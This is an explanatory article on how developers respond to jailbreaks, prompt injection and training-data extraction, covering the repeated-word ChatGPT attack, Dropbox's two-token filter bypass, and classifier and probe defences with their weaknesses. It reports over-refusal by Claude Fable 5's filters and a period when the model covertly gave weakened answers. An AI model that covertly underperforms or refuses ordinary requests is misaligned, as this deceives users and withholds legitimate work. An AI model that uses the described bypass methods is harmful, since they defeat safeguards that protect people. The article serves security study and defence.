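# How language model vulnerabilities are fixed, refused, forbidden and disclosed

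## What a vulnerability in a language model is, and where it can be fixed

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their models to the public through chat apps, and to other companies through programming interfaces, or APIs, which those companies use to build their own products. The developers try to keep the models from doing certain things, such as reciting private data or helping someone write malware, but people keep finding inputs that make the models do them. A developer who learns of such an input can change the system, train the model to decline, forbid the use, or do nothing. These responses differ greatly in how much of the problem they leave in place.

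In computer security, a *vulnerability* is a flaw in a system that someone could attack, and an *exploit* is a particular attack that takes advantage of it. One vulnerability can have many exploits, so stopping one exploit can leave the vulnerability in place.

### The software case: SQL injection

Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a programmer builds each query by adding whatever a visitor types into a form to the end of a ready-made command. A visitor who types a customer's name gets that customer's record, but if the visitor types a fragment of SQL, it can change the command, and the database may return the whole table. The vulnerability is this way of building queries, and each fragment that works is an exploit.

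The quickest response is a firewall rule that drops any request containing the reported fragment. This is a *patch*, a change that stops a particular exploit whether or not the vulnerability remains. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for programmers, calls it a "virtual patch" in its *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* because it blocks the attack without changing the application's code. OWASP considers halving the exposure in ten minutes better than eliminating it in two days, but it advises against rules that match only the exact text of one attack. If the form field should only ever hold a number, a better rule rejects everything else. This blocks any SQL fragment sent through that field, although the code behind it is still vulnerable.

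A *fix* is a change that removes the vulnerability itself, and SQL injection has one. The programmer writes the whole command first, with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text to the database separately as the value for that blank. According to OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, these "prepared statements" let the database always distinguish code from data, whatever anyone types. If an attacker enters a fragment of SQL, the database searches for a customer with that text as a name, so the programmer doesn't need to foresee the particular fragment.

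### What people find in language models

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and a jailbreak disguises such a request so that the model answers it. The disguise can be as simple as randomly alternating capital letters, an example Anthropic gives. A *universal* jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow one works for only one or a few. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives "Do Anything Now" as its example of a universal jailbreak. This was a text that people attached to their questions in ChatGPT's early days.

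*Prompt injection* means giving a model instructions that override the ones it should follow. In the direct form, the user types these instructions. For example, a customer might get a shop's assistant to write sonnets when it was set up only to discuss orders. The line between direct injection and a jailbreak is blurry, and one prompt can be both. In the indirect form, the instructions are in something the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow it even though the candidate never touches the recruiter's system.

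*Training-data extraction* gets a model to reproduce text it memorised in training. A model given the opening of a famous poem will often reproduce the rest word for word, which is harmless. But a model can also memorise a stranger's email address, and in 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to output text of that sort. Microsoft classes this as "training data reconstruction" and has a separate entry for attacks that recover what other users have typed.

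AI products also contain plenty of ordinary software with ordinary bugs. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) distinguishes these bugs from language model vulnerabilities by whether the model's own action triggers the flaw. LangChain, a toolkit for building products on language models, had a mathematics feature in which text sent to the model could lead it to write code that the surrounding program then ran, so the model was part of the attack. By contrast, a malicious model file runs an attacker's code as soon as a program loads it, without anyone prompting the model. Programmers knew about this weakness long before language models existed.

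### The layers of a deployed model

The product that a user talks to is a stack of parts, and not everyone can change every part.

| Layer | What it is | Who can change it | Roughly how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and weights | The text the model learned from, and the billions of numbers that training produced | The developer | Weeks to months |
| Safety training | Further training that teaches the model to decline some requests | The developer | Days to weeks, plus testing |
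| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text | The developer, or the company building the product | Minutes |
| Safety classifiers | Smaller AI systems that inspect requests or replies and block those they judge harmful | Mostly the developer | Minutes to adjust, days or weeks to retrain |
| Tools and permissions | What the model can reach: email, files, the web, a machine to run code on | The company building the product, sometimes the user | Hours to days |
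| Accounts and terms | Who may use the system, and for what | The developer | At once for an account, longer for new terms |

Safety training adjusts the same weights that earlier training produced, so it is better described as a stage of training than as a separate part of the model. It can teach a model not to reproduce a memorised text while leaving the text in the weights.

These times are only orders of magnitude, but two recent cases show roughly how much they vary. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and researchers at Amazon soon found a way past its safeguards. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The suspension was made at the accounts layer and took effect at once. The technical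 remedy, a newly trained classifier, took until the end of the month. By Anthropic's figures, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also produces more *false positives*, meaning harmless requests that the system blocks. Access returned on July 1.

The other case was fixed faster. In September 2025 OpenAI described an attack on ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on its own. Testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had combined ordinary software bugs with a hijacking of the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. It presumably helped that part of the attack relied on ordinary bugs, which an engineer can correct in the code.

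Developers stack these layers, which they call defence in depth, because none of them is reliable alone. Models with safety training plus filters on input and output are increasingly common, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), yet attackers still succeed at a high rate. Defence in depth also depends on the developer running the model. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the classifiers and with a new system prompt. Later patches reach that copy only if its owner installs them.

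### Why software habits transfer poorly

An engineer can trace a SQL injection vulnerability to a faulty line of code, but a language model has no such line because its behaviour comes from billions of weights that no one wrote by hand. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) note in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that dealing with a flaw in a machine-learning model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining what it is for.

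Prompt injection is the clearest example, because it looks so much like SQL injection. Both happen when a system treats data as instructions. But a database handles the two differently, and prepared statements enforce the difference. David C argues that a language model only ever predicts the next token, and that a recruiter's instructions and a candidate's CV reach it as one stream of text. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by marking the untrusted text or training the model to give it less weight, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that developers will never mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, and advises designers to limit what the model can do when an attack succeeds. This argument rests on how present models work, and a different architecture could weaken it.

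Models usually pick each token with some randomness, so a prompt can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. Cattell and colleagues observe that such models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic gave rates (about 50%, over 99%) where a software vendor would say whether an attack works. This randomness also changes which reports are useful. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some spam, so its maker learns very little from one missed email. Cattell and colleagues would have researchers report a repeatable way of getting past the filter instead.

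For many jailbreaks, what counts as a failure depends on policy. In July 2026 Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and warned that the sorting might change. The policy partly aims to stop the model from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and Anthropic is much less concerned about flaws those models can find too. An answer that counts as a serious failure today could therefore become a minor one once a competitor's model can find the same flaw, even if Fable 5 has not changed. Similarly, someone who coaxes a model into revealing its hidden system prompt gets past a restriction, but neither Anthropic nor Microsoft treats this as a security flaw, and Anthropic publishes its own system prompts.

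If an attacker can read another customer's email through an AI assistant, that is a failure under any policy. Microsoft separates security vulnerabilities, which it grades by severity, from harmful content, which it sorts only into what it will investigate and what it won't.

### Fix, patch, refusal, block, prohibition

Suppose a model has memorised a private person's phone number, and a researcher finds a prompt that makes the model recite it. Anything the developer does in response is *remediation*. Retraining the model without the number would be a fix, since there would be nothing left to extract. Filtering out the researcher's prompt would be a patch. The developer could also train the model to decline requests for private phone numbers, and a reply in which the model declines because of such training is a *refusal*. If a separate system around the model stops any reply that seems to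 contain a phone number, that is a *block*. A rule in the terms of service against extracting personal data is a *prohibition*, which forbids a use without making it impossible.

Only the first of these removes the number from the weights. A refusal or a block withholds it, more or less reliably, and a prohibition changes only what users are allowed to do. The terms can overlap. A developer may patch an exploit by training a refusal or adding a block, and may use a block to enforce a prohibition. For instance, Anthropic's commercial terms restrict using Claude to develop competing AI models, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists a classifier category for requests that could help someone do so. Harmless machine-learning work can also trigger the classifier.

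Developers sometimes distinguish between a patch and a fix themselves. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers attacked the company's classifiers. They found that a false claim of human review could get a request past the classifiers, and Anthropic patched that. For a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges in an encoding, Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of vulnerability "rather than simply patching this individual exploit". Even if that worked completely, it repaired only the classifier system. The model could still produce the harmful text, so whether the result counts as a fix depends on whether one means the classifiers or the model.

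Users often can't tell which of these remedies they have run into. A chat user who reads "I can't help with that" may have met a refusal, a block or the effect of a line in the system prompt. Programmers get better signals. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes classifier interventions, which carry a special code, from error messages for invalid input and from the model's own refusals, which arrive as ordinary text. But the labels are little help, because Anthropic's code for a classifier's block is "refusal", while a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute records the same event as "content_filter", as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains.

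For about a day after its launch in June 2026, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI models without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Researchers protested, and the company apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust and takes longer to build, while it could aim a hidden one more narrowly and ship it sooner (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Under the new arrangement, flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees the switch.

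When a prompt fails a few days after a researcher reports it, the researcher can't easily tell why. The developer may have removed the weakness or filtered only that prompt, or the attempt may have failed by chance. Running the prompt on the old version would help settle this, but most commercial models are behind closed APIs. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of these APIs cannot see which version they have or reproduce a problem after it has been fixed.

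## The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT

In the summer of 2023, when asked to repeat a single word forever, ChatGPT would break off after a few hundred repetitions and produce unrelated text, some of it copied word for word from its training data. By December the same prompt got a refusal, an error message or a warning about OpenAI's terms. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, published the attack in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* after giving OpenAI 90 days to respond. They argued that blocking repeated words would not fix the underlying vulnerability, and later work has largely supported them.

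### What the attack produced

The team spent about $200 on queries to gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data, several megabytes in all. The longest, at over 4,000 characters, was a website's terms of service. The team also recovered complete poems, snippets of code, the abstract of a *Nature* paper and a Bitcoin address. One reply contained the email signature of a company's founder, including a phone number.

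To see how common this was, the researchers searched 15,000 outputs for personal details such as phone numbers, addresses and birthdays, then checked whether those details existed outside the model. They found memorised personal details in 16.9% of the outputs. When an output seemed to contain such details, they were genuine 85.8% of the time.

The team had first tried an older method, which gives a model random snippets of web text to continue. With that method, only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output was long verbatim copies, which made it look more private than any other model they tested. With the repeated word, ChatGPT produced memorised text about 150 times as often, and in the strongest setting more than 5% of its output was verbatim copy.

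### How the researchers confirmed the match

A model can invent a plausible phone number or news report, so the researchers had to show that the text existed before ChatGPT produced it. Because OpenAI keeps its training data secret, they combined four large public collections of text, mostly from the web, into one of about nine terabytes, and assumed that much of it overlapped with what OpenAI had used. They indexed it with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, a computer can find any passage quickly.

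They counted a match only when at least 50 tokens in a row, a little under 40 words, were identical. To choose this threshold, they looked at news articles written after the collections were complete. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. They also threw out repetitive strings such as lists of numbers, which can match by accident.

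This test misses many memorised passages because it counts a passage as new if its source is outside the nine terabytes. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found 150 on the web, while the automatic test had found only 70. The total amount that ChatGPT had memorised is much less certain. The team estimated that a better-funded attacker could extract about a gigabyte, but they got this figure by assuming that ChatGPT behaves like GPT-Neo, a much smaller open model.

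### Two vulnerabilities behind one exploit

The repeated word somehow made ChatGPT stop acting as a chat assistant and go back to simply continuing text, which the researchers call *divergence*. They think the exploit relied on two vulnerabilities: ChatGPT had memorised a lot of its training data, and it could diverge from its chat training. OpenAI could stop the exploit by training the model to refuse such requests, or by filtering out prompts that repeat a word many times. Both vulnerabilities would remain, though, and very different exploits might use them.

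There is good evidence that the memorisation didn't depend on the exploit. The team took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had recited, removed the last 50 tokens from each, and gave ChatGPT the rest. It supplied the missing ending in only 3.5% of cases. A sibling model that OpenAI sold without the conversational training, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, supplied the ending in 75% of cases. Chat training had apparently hidden the memorised text without removing it, so anyone who tested ChatGPT in the ordinary way would have concluded that it memorised very little.

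Divergence is harder to explain. In the sibling model, the chance of repeating the word again fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repetitions. During training, a special marker separates documents, and a model learns to start afresh after it. The researchers suspect that a long run of a single token has a similar effect. They found internal signs of this in LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, but they present the explanation as speculation.

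### What a fix would have required

To remove the memorisation, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model so that it memorised nothing sensitive, and even that might not have been enough. Models memorise repeated text most readily. The makers of Pythia, a family of open models, trained one version without duplicate documents, yet Nasr and colleagues could extract almost as much from it as from the version trained with duplicates.

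The researchers suspect that ChatGPT memorised so much because OpenAI trained it on the same text many times. This can make commercial sense because a small model that trains for longer can match a larger one and costs less to run. If they are right, a ChatGPT that leaked less would also have cost more to run or performed worse. But this is a guess, because OpenAI has never published how it trained gpt-3.5-turbo.

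Fixing divergence would have required keeping the model in its assistant role no matter what anyone typed, and nobody knew how to guarantee that.

Memorisation seems to matter more to the data leak than divergence does. LLaMA 7B also diverges when it repeats a word, but it didn't emit training data, so a model can diverge without revealing any. If ChatGPT had never diverged, it would still have contained the memorised passages, and someone might have extracted them another way. A full fix therefore meant retraining, but OpenAI had a live product and 90 days. A filter was a reasonable first response, just as a firewall rule is for SQL injection.

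### A refusal, a block and an apparent prohibition

Milad Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on July 11, 2023, while working on attacks for another paper. On July 31 his team ran its first analysis and realised that the output matched a public dataset. In early August several other people noticed the behaviour but did not recognise the output as training data. Nasr's team sent OpenAI a draft on August 30 and published on November 28.

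By then the prompt no longer worked, at least for one reporter. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* describes a failed attempt to reproduce the attack, which ChatGPT summarised as "Repeating 'poem' request denied". Over the following days people ran into different responses:

- Sometimes ChatGPT declined at once. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why* quotes one of its replies to Business Insider: "I'm sorry, I can't fulfill that request." This looks like a refusal.
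- Sometimes ChatGPT began to repeat the word and an error message stopped it after several dozen repetitions, as Mezha.Media reported. The message said that the content "may violate our content policy or terms of use" and invited feedback from users who thought it a mistake. This was a block on the reply.
- Programmers who used the API found that it rejected any prompt in which a single token appeared too many times, which was a block on the request.

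404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported on December 4 that ChatGPT now showed an error message flagging the request as a breach of its terms and content policy. Reporters who looked for such a rule couldn't find one. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI's usage policies didn't restrict the repetition of words and had last been updated on March 23, months before anyone discovered the attack.

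The closest match was a clause in the terms of use against "any automated or programmatic method to extract data or output", which describes a script sending thousands of prompts better than a person typing one. The terms also barred attempts to discover the underlying components of OpenAI's models. That could perhaps cover a deliberate attempt at extraction, but hardly a casual request to repeat "computer". The warning mentioned neither repetition nor training data, and reads like a stock message that OpenAI attached to a new filter. If so, OpenAI worded a block as a prohibition, and users had no way to learn what they had done wrong.

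### How Dropbox got past the filter

Nasr and colleagues had written that only words consisting of a single token caused divergence, and OpenAI's filter on the API covered repeated single tokens. Dropbox uses OpenAI's models in its products, and two of its security researchers, Breitenbach and Wood (2024), tested what the filter left out. In *Bye Bye Bye*, they report that repeated sequences of two tokens also caused divergence, both in GPT-3.5 and in GPT-4, which the 2023 attack paper hadn't covered.

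GPT-3.5 produced parts of the manual for a programming tool, and GPT-4 produced a passage from the Book of Genesis. This evidence is weaker than the original team's. The longest identical run from the manual was 43 tokens, short of the 50-token threshold, although several long matches with one page are unlikely to be coincidental. The Genesis passage was close to a published translation but not identical, and many websites quote the Bible. OpenAI still confirmed both findings as training-data extraction vulnerabilities.

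Dropbox reported the findings to OpenAI on January 24, 2024, and by January 29 the API was rejecting the longer repeated sequences too. OpenAI had asked for up to 90 days before publication but let Dropbox publish in March. The broader filter still only blocked repetition and did not change what the models had memorised.

Repetition could also do harm without revealing training data. In April 2023, before Nasr's team noticed anything, Dropbox found that long repeated sequences could make OpenAI's models ignore their instructions. A user could exploit this against any product that inserts the user's text into a longer prompt.

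### What is known of OpenAI's motive

OpenAI did not immediately answer 404 Media's request for comment on the attack. Nasr and colleagues thank the company for working with them to mitigate the attack, and OpenAI later treated Dropbox's report as a security matter. Both facts suggest OpenAI wanted to stop the leak of training data.

ChatGPT gave Business Insider three other reasons: it couldn't perform endless tasks, repetition served no useful purpose, and such requests were "spammy or unhelpful". These answers are weak evidence of OpenAI's reasons, because a model asked why it has a restriction will produce a plausible explanation even if it has no information about why its developer imposed it.

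People discussing the story online guessed that OpenAI wanted to save on computing, since an endless reply keeps expensive machines busy. Others thought the cost would be trivial and noted that API customers pay for every token anyway. Dropbox's tests give the first guess some support. Breitenbach and Wood sent GPT-4 a request of a few tokens, and it was still producing text when the connection timed out after ten minutes. They estimated the full reply might have taken thirty minutes. OpenAI then added a time limit for long requests, though it didn't confirm this finding as a bug.

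Computing costs may have played a part, but they poorly explain the first filter on the API. Repeating a two-token phrase takes about as much computing as repeating a single token for the same length of output, yet OpenAI blocked only repeated single tokens until Dropbox showed that repeating longer sequences could also extract data.

### Extraction from later models

The team later demonstrated another exploit of the kind it had warned about. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, adds a second attack that uses *fine-tuning*. This is a service through which customers train a copy of a model further on their own examples. Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT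 through OpenAI's public API to weaken its chat training, and that the altered model produced pieces of *New York Times* articles it had memorised before the fine-tuning.

SPY Lab, a research group at ETH Zurich, says that this attack extracted five times as many training documents as the repeated-word attack and could also target particular documents. A filter on repeated words does not stop it. The attacker must make a modified copy of the model, so the attack is weak evidence of what an ordinary ChatGPT user might see by accident. But it is strong evidence that the memorised text was still in the weights.

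Researchers still disagree about how much memorised text fine-tuning can recover. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They report that the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper, a co-author of the 2023 attack paper, considers this measurement invalid because it counts any match of five words or more, pools matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt, and uses prompts whose summaries already supply many names and phrases. Cooper also wanted Liu and colleagues to run the same procedure on books published after the models' training, which the models can't have memorised. Without such a test, it is hard to know how many matches are coincidences.

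The objection to short matches seems right. When Liu and colleagues tested the models on authors absent from the fine-tuning data, the matches covered an average of 49% of each book. But only 5.6% of the matched words were in runs of more than 50 words, or about 3% of a book. The share varied widely, though, and with GPT-4o, runs of that length covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Cooper accepts the long matches as genuine extraction and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorised text.

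Some production models recited books without fine-tuning. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four models the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked for more. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. In their best runs on the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Only Claude and GPT-4.1 had to be jailbroken first.

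The settings differed from model to model, so these figures can't be used as a ranking, and they are far from typical. The team mostly chose books that an earlier study had found an open model to have memorised heavily, and most experiments still recovered 10% or less. Safeguards also made some difference. Jailbreaking GPT-4.1 took about 20 times as many attempts as jailbreaking Claude, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Newer models have since replaced all four, and these results can't show how much the newer ones would recite.

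Ahmed and colleagues told the four developers about the method on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days, as Nasr's team had done two years earlier. By late November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat app, which may have been a routine retirement. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the method still worked on some of the systems.

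## Blocking requests with filters and classifiers

OpenAI stopped the repeated-word attack by adding filters to ChatGPT without changing the model. Filtering is usually the quickest technical response to a reported exploit, because engineers can build, test and withdraw a filter without retraining the model. But the model can still produce the harmful text if a request gets past the filter, and a filter broad enough to be useful will also stop some harmless requests.

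### From a report to a patch

Suppose a researcher reports that a model explains how to make a toxin when the user presents the request as a scene in a play. The engineers confirm this and then collect more examples, because a classifier trained on one prompt might recognise little else. They can have another language model write hundreds of variants that present other harmful requests in the same way. They then add harmless requests, including some that resemble the attack, such as real questions about plays, and train the classifier on all of these examples.

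The classifier gives each new request a score. The engineers choose a *threshold*, the score above which the system blocks a request, and test the classifier on ordinary traffic and on attacks it has not seen. They may first run it in "shadow" mode, where it scores real requests without blocking any. Then they let it block requests, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well this works when the developer has seen very few attacks. They gave each defence one successful example of each of six known jailbreaking methods. A language model summarised the trick in each example and reused it for other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per method. The researchers built several defences from the results, then attacked three models again with the original methods and with altered versions that used, for instance, a different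 cipher.

One defence was a string filter. A language model wrote *regular expressions*, which are patterns for matching text, and refined them until they matched the example attacks but not a set of harmless prompts. The filter cut the success rate of the original attacks more than 15-fold but did much worse on the altered ones. This is expected of a defence that matches wording, and OpenAI's first filter missed repeated pairs of tokens for the same reason.

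The best defence, a retrained classifier, cut the success rate more than 240-fold on the original attacks and more than 15-fold on the altered ones. Peng and colleagues set its threshold to keep the old refusal rate, so the improvement didn't come simply from blocking more requests. On a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. This last result may somewhat favour the retrained classifier, because its training included harmless requests from the same collection, which the original classifier had probably never seen.

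The study also assumed that the developer finds out about a jailbreak once it has succeeded, so the method can't help with one that nobody notices. The altered attacks came from a list prepared in advance, not from someone adapting them to the new classifier. Three of the five researchers, Peng, Perez and Sharma, later worked on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which use generated variants to prepare for attacks before anyone reports them.

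### What a threshold costs

A classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks only 0.5% of harmless ones can still block mostly harmless requests. If a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, this classifier blocks 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 500 is harmful. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a small error rate on them produces many errors.

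If the engineers raise the threshold so that the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest, it lets through four more harmful requests and blocks about 45,000 fewer harmless ones. This is an improvement if the four requests produce insulting jokes, but not if they produce usable instructions for a nerve agent.

Developers have to put this judgement into numbers. For the 2025 version of its classifiers, Anthropic first set limits on false positives, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on one collection of longer conversations. It then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. Google's researchers instead gave each kind of error a weight. They counted blocking an everyday request ten times as heavily as missing an attack, and blocking a harmless question about hacking less than half as heavily as missing an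 attack.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's method starts from a *constitution*, here a plain-English list of what the classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, it lists explaining high-school chemistry as allowed and acquiring restricted chemicals as forbidden. A language model without safety training writes training requests and replies for every category. Other programs then translate and paraphrase them, or wrap them in known jailbreaks. If the policy changes, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new training data.

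The 2025 system had an input classifier, which checked the user's prompt, and an output classifier, which checked the reply as the model wrote it. At each token, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete reply was to be harmful, and it stopped the reply if the estimate passed a threshold. Users could therefore start reading before the reply was finished.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 did so, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. The company offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten, even though the graders accepted answers with half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a software bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

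But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's chat app, too much for practical use. Anthropic then trained a more permissive system aimed at chemical weapons. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds not in its training data, while the model alone blocked 14%. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, though chemistry questions were refused more often, and running the classifiers required 23.7% more computation.

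The result from human attackers and the low refusal rate thus come from different systems, and the second system's 95% was measured on machine-generated attacks. Human attackers are harder to stop. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that participants in a 2025 public challenge broke Anthropic's classifier system after five days and roughly 3,700 hours of combined work. One participant found a universal jailbreak.

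Further tests revealed weaknesses in the two-classifier design. Some attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Others had the model replace sensitive terms with harmless ones, so the reply looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, built around an *exchange classifier* that reads each reply together with the prompt.

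An exchange classifier large enough to work well takes a lot of compute, so the final version checks in two stages. The first stage uses very little compute, screens every conversation, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. It can be oversensitive because a false alarm only triggers a second check. Anthropic built the system in steps and had people attack each version, trying to get answers to eight weapons questions. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got at least six useful answers.

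| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because so few serious jailbreaks were found. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four, so finding only one is encouraging but could partly be luck. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but needed much effort and automated tools.

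Anthropic compares the final version's refusal rate of 0.05%, or 5,000 in every 10 million requests, with the 0.38% rate from 2025. The improvement is smaller against the older design in Anthropic's own table, which refused 0.073%, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The 0.05% rate comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and includes any requests that the system was right to flag.

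### Probes that read a model's activations

The first stage in Anthropic's final version is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a language model's activations. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes each token, and they carry information about the text so far. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Anthropic estimates that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

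Anthropic averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. If the conversation goes to the second stage, the system combines the probe's score, weighted at 55%, with the larger classifier's, weighted at 45%. Together they work better than either alone, apparently because they tend to make different mistakes.

Google uses probes on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts and conversations and tested them on other kinds of input, including prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, classify the same requests. Lower is better for every figure in the table.

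| Test | Simple linear probe | Google's chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding requests blocked | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions blocked | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
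| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The simple probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages its scores over the whole text. One harmful sentence among hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code hardly changes the average. Google's chosen probe scores windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, so one harmful sentence can still produce a high score. The researchers could have trained a probe directly on long prompts, but that took 22 times as much compute.

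On the weighted measure of errors, the chosen probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade that sent only uncertain cases to Flash did slightly better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, although the margins of error overlap. Google has put probes like this into its public Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues warn that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt. The last row of the table shows how well a simple disguise still works.

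Cybersecurity requests are hard for any classifier to judge because a request to find flaws in code reads the same whether it comes from the programmer who wrote it or from someone planning to break in. In June 2026, one of the world's most capable models went offline for more than two weeks because of this ambiguity.

### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same underlying model. It released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners. It released Fable 5 to the public and relied heavily on classifiers to keep users from using the model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

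Anthropic gave those classifiers what it calls a *safety margin* by setting them to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. Suppose a classifier rates requests from 0 to 100 for danger, and the truly harmful ones start at 70. If the classifier blocks requests at a threshold of 70, a disguise that lowers a request's score by 15 points lets through harmful requests rated up to 85. With a threshold of 40, the same disguise only lets through harmless requests rated up to 55. However, the lower threshold also blocks honest users' harmless requests rated between 40 and 70, and a disguise that lowers scores by 40 points would still let through some harmful requests.

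Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and users noticed immediately. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, gave the question "What is protein?" as an example of how strict the filters were. The filters also interfered with attempts to measure the model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% if refusals counted as wrong answers.

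### Amazon's report and the order of 12 June

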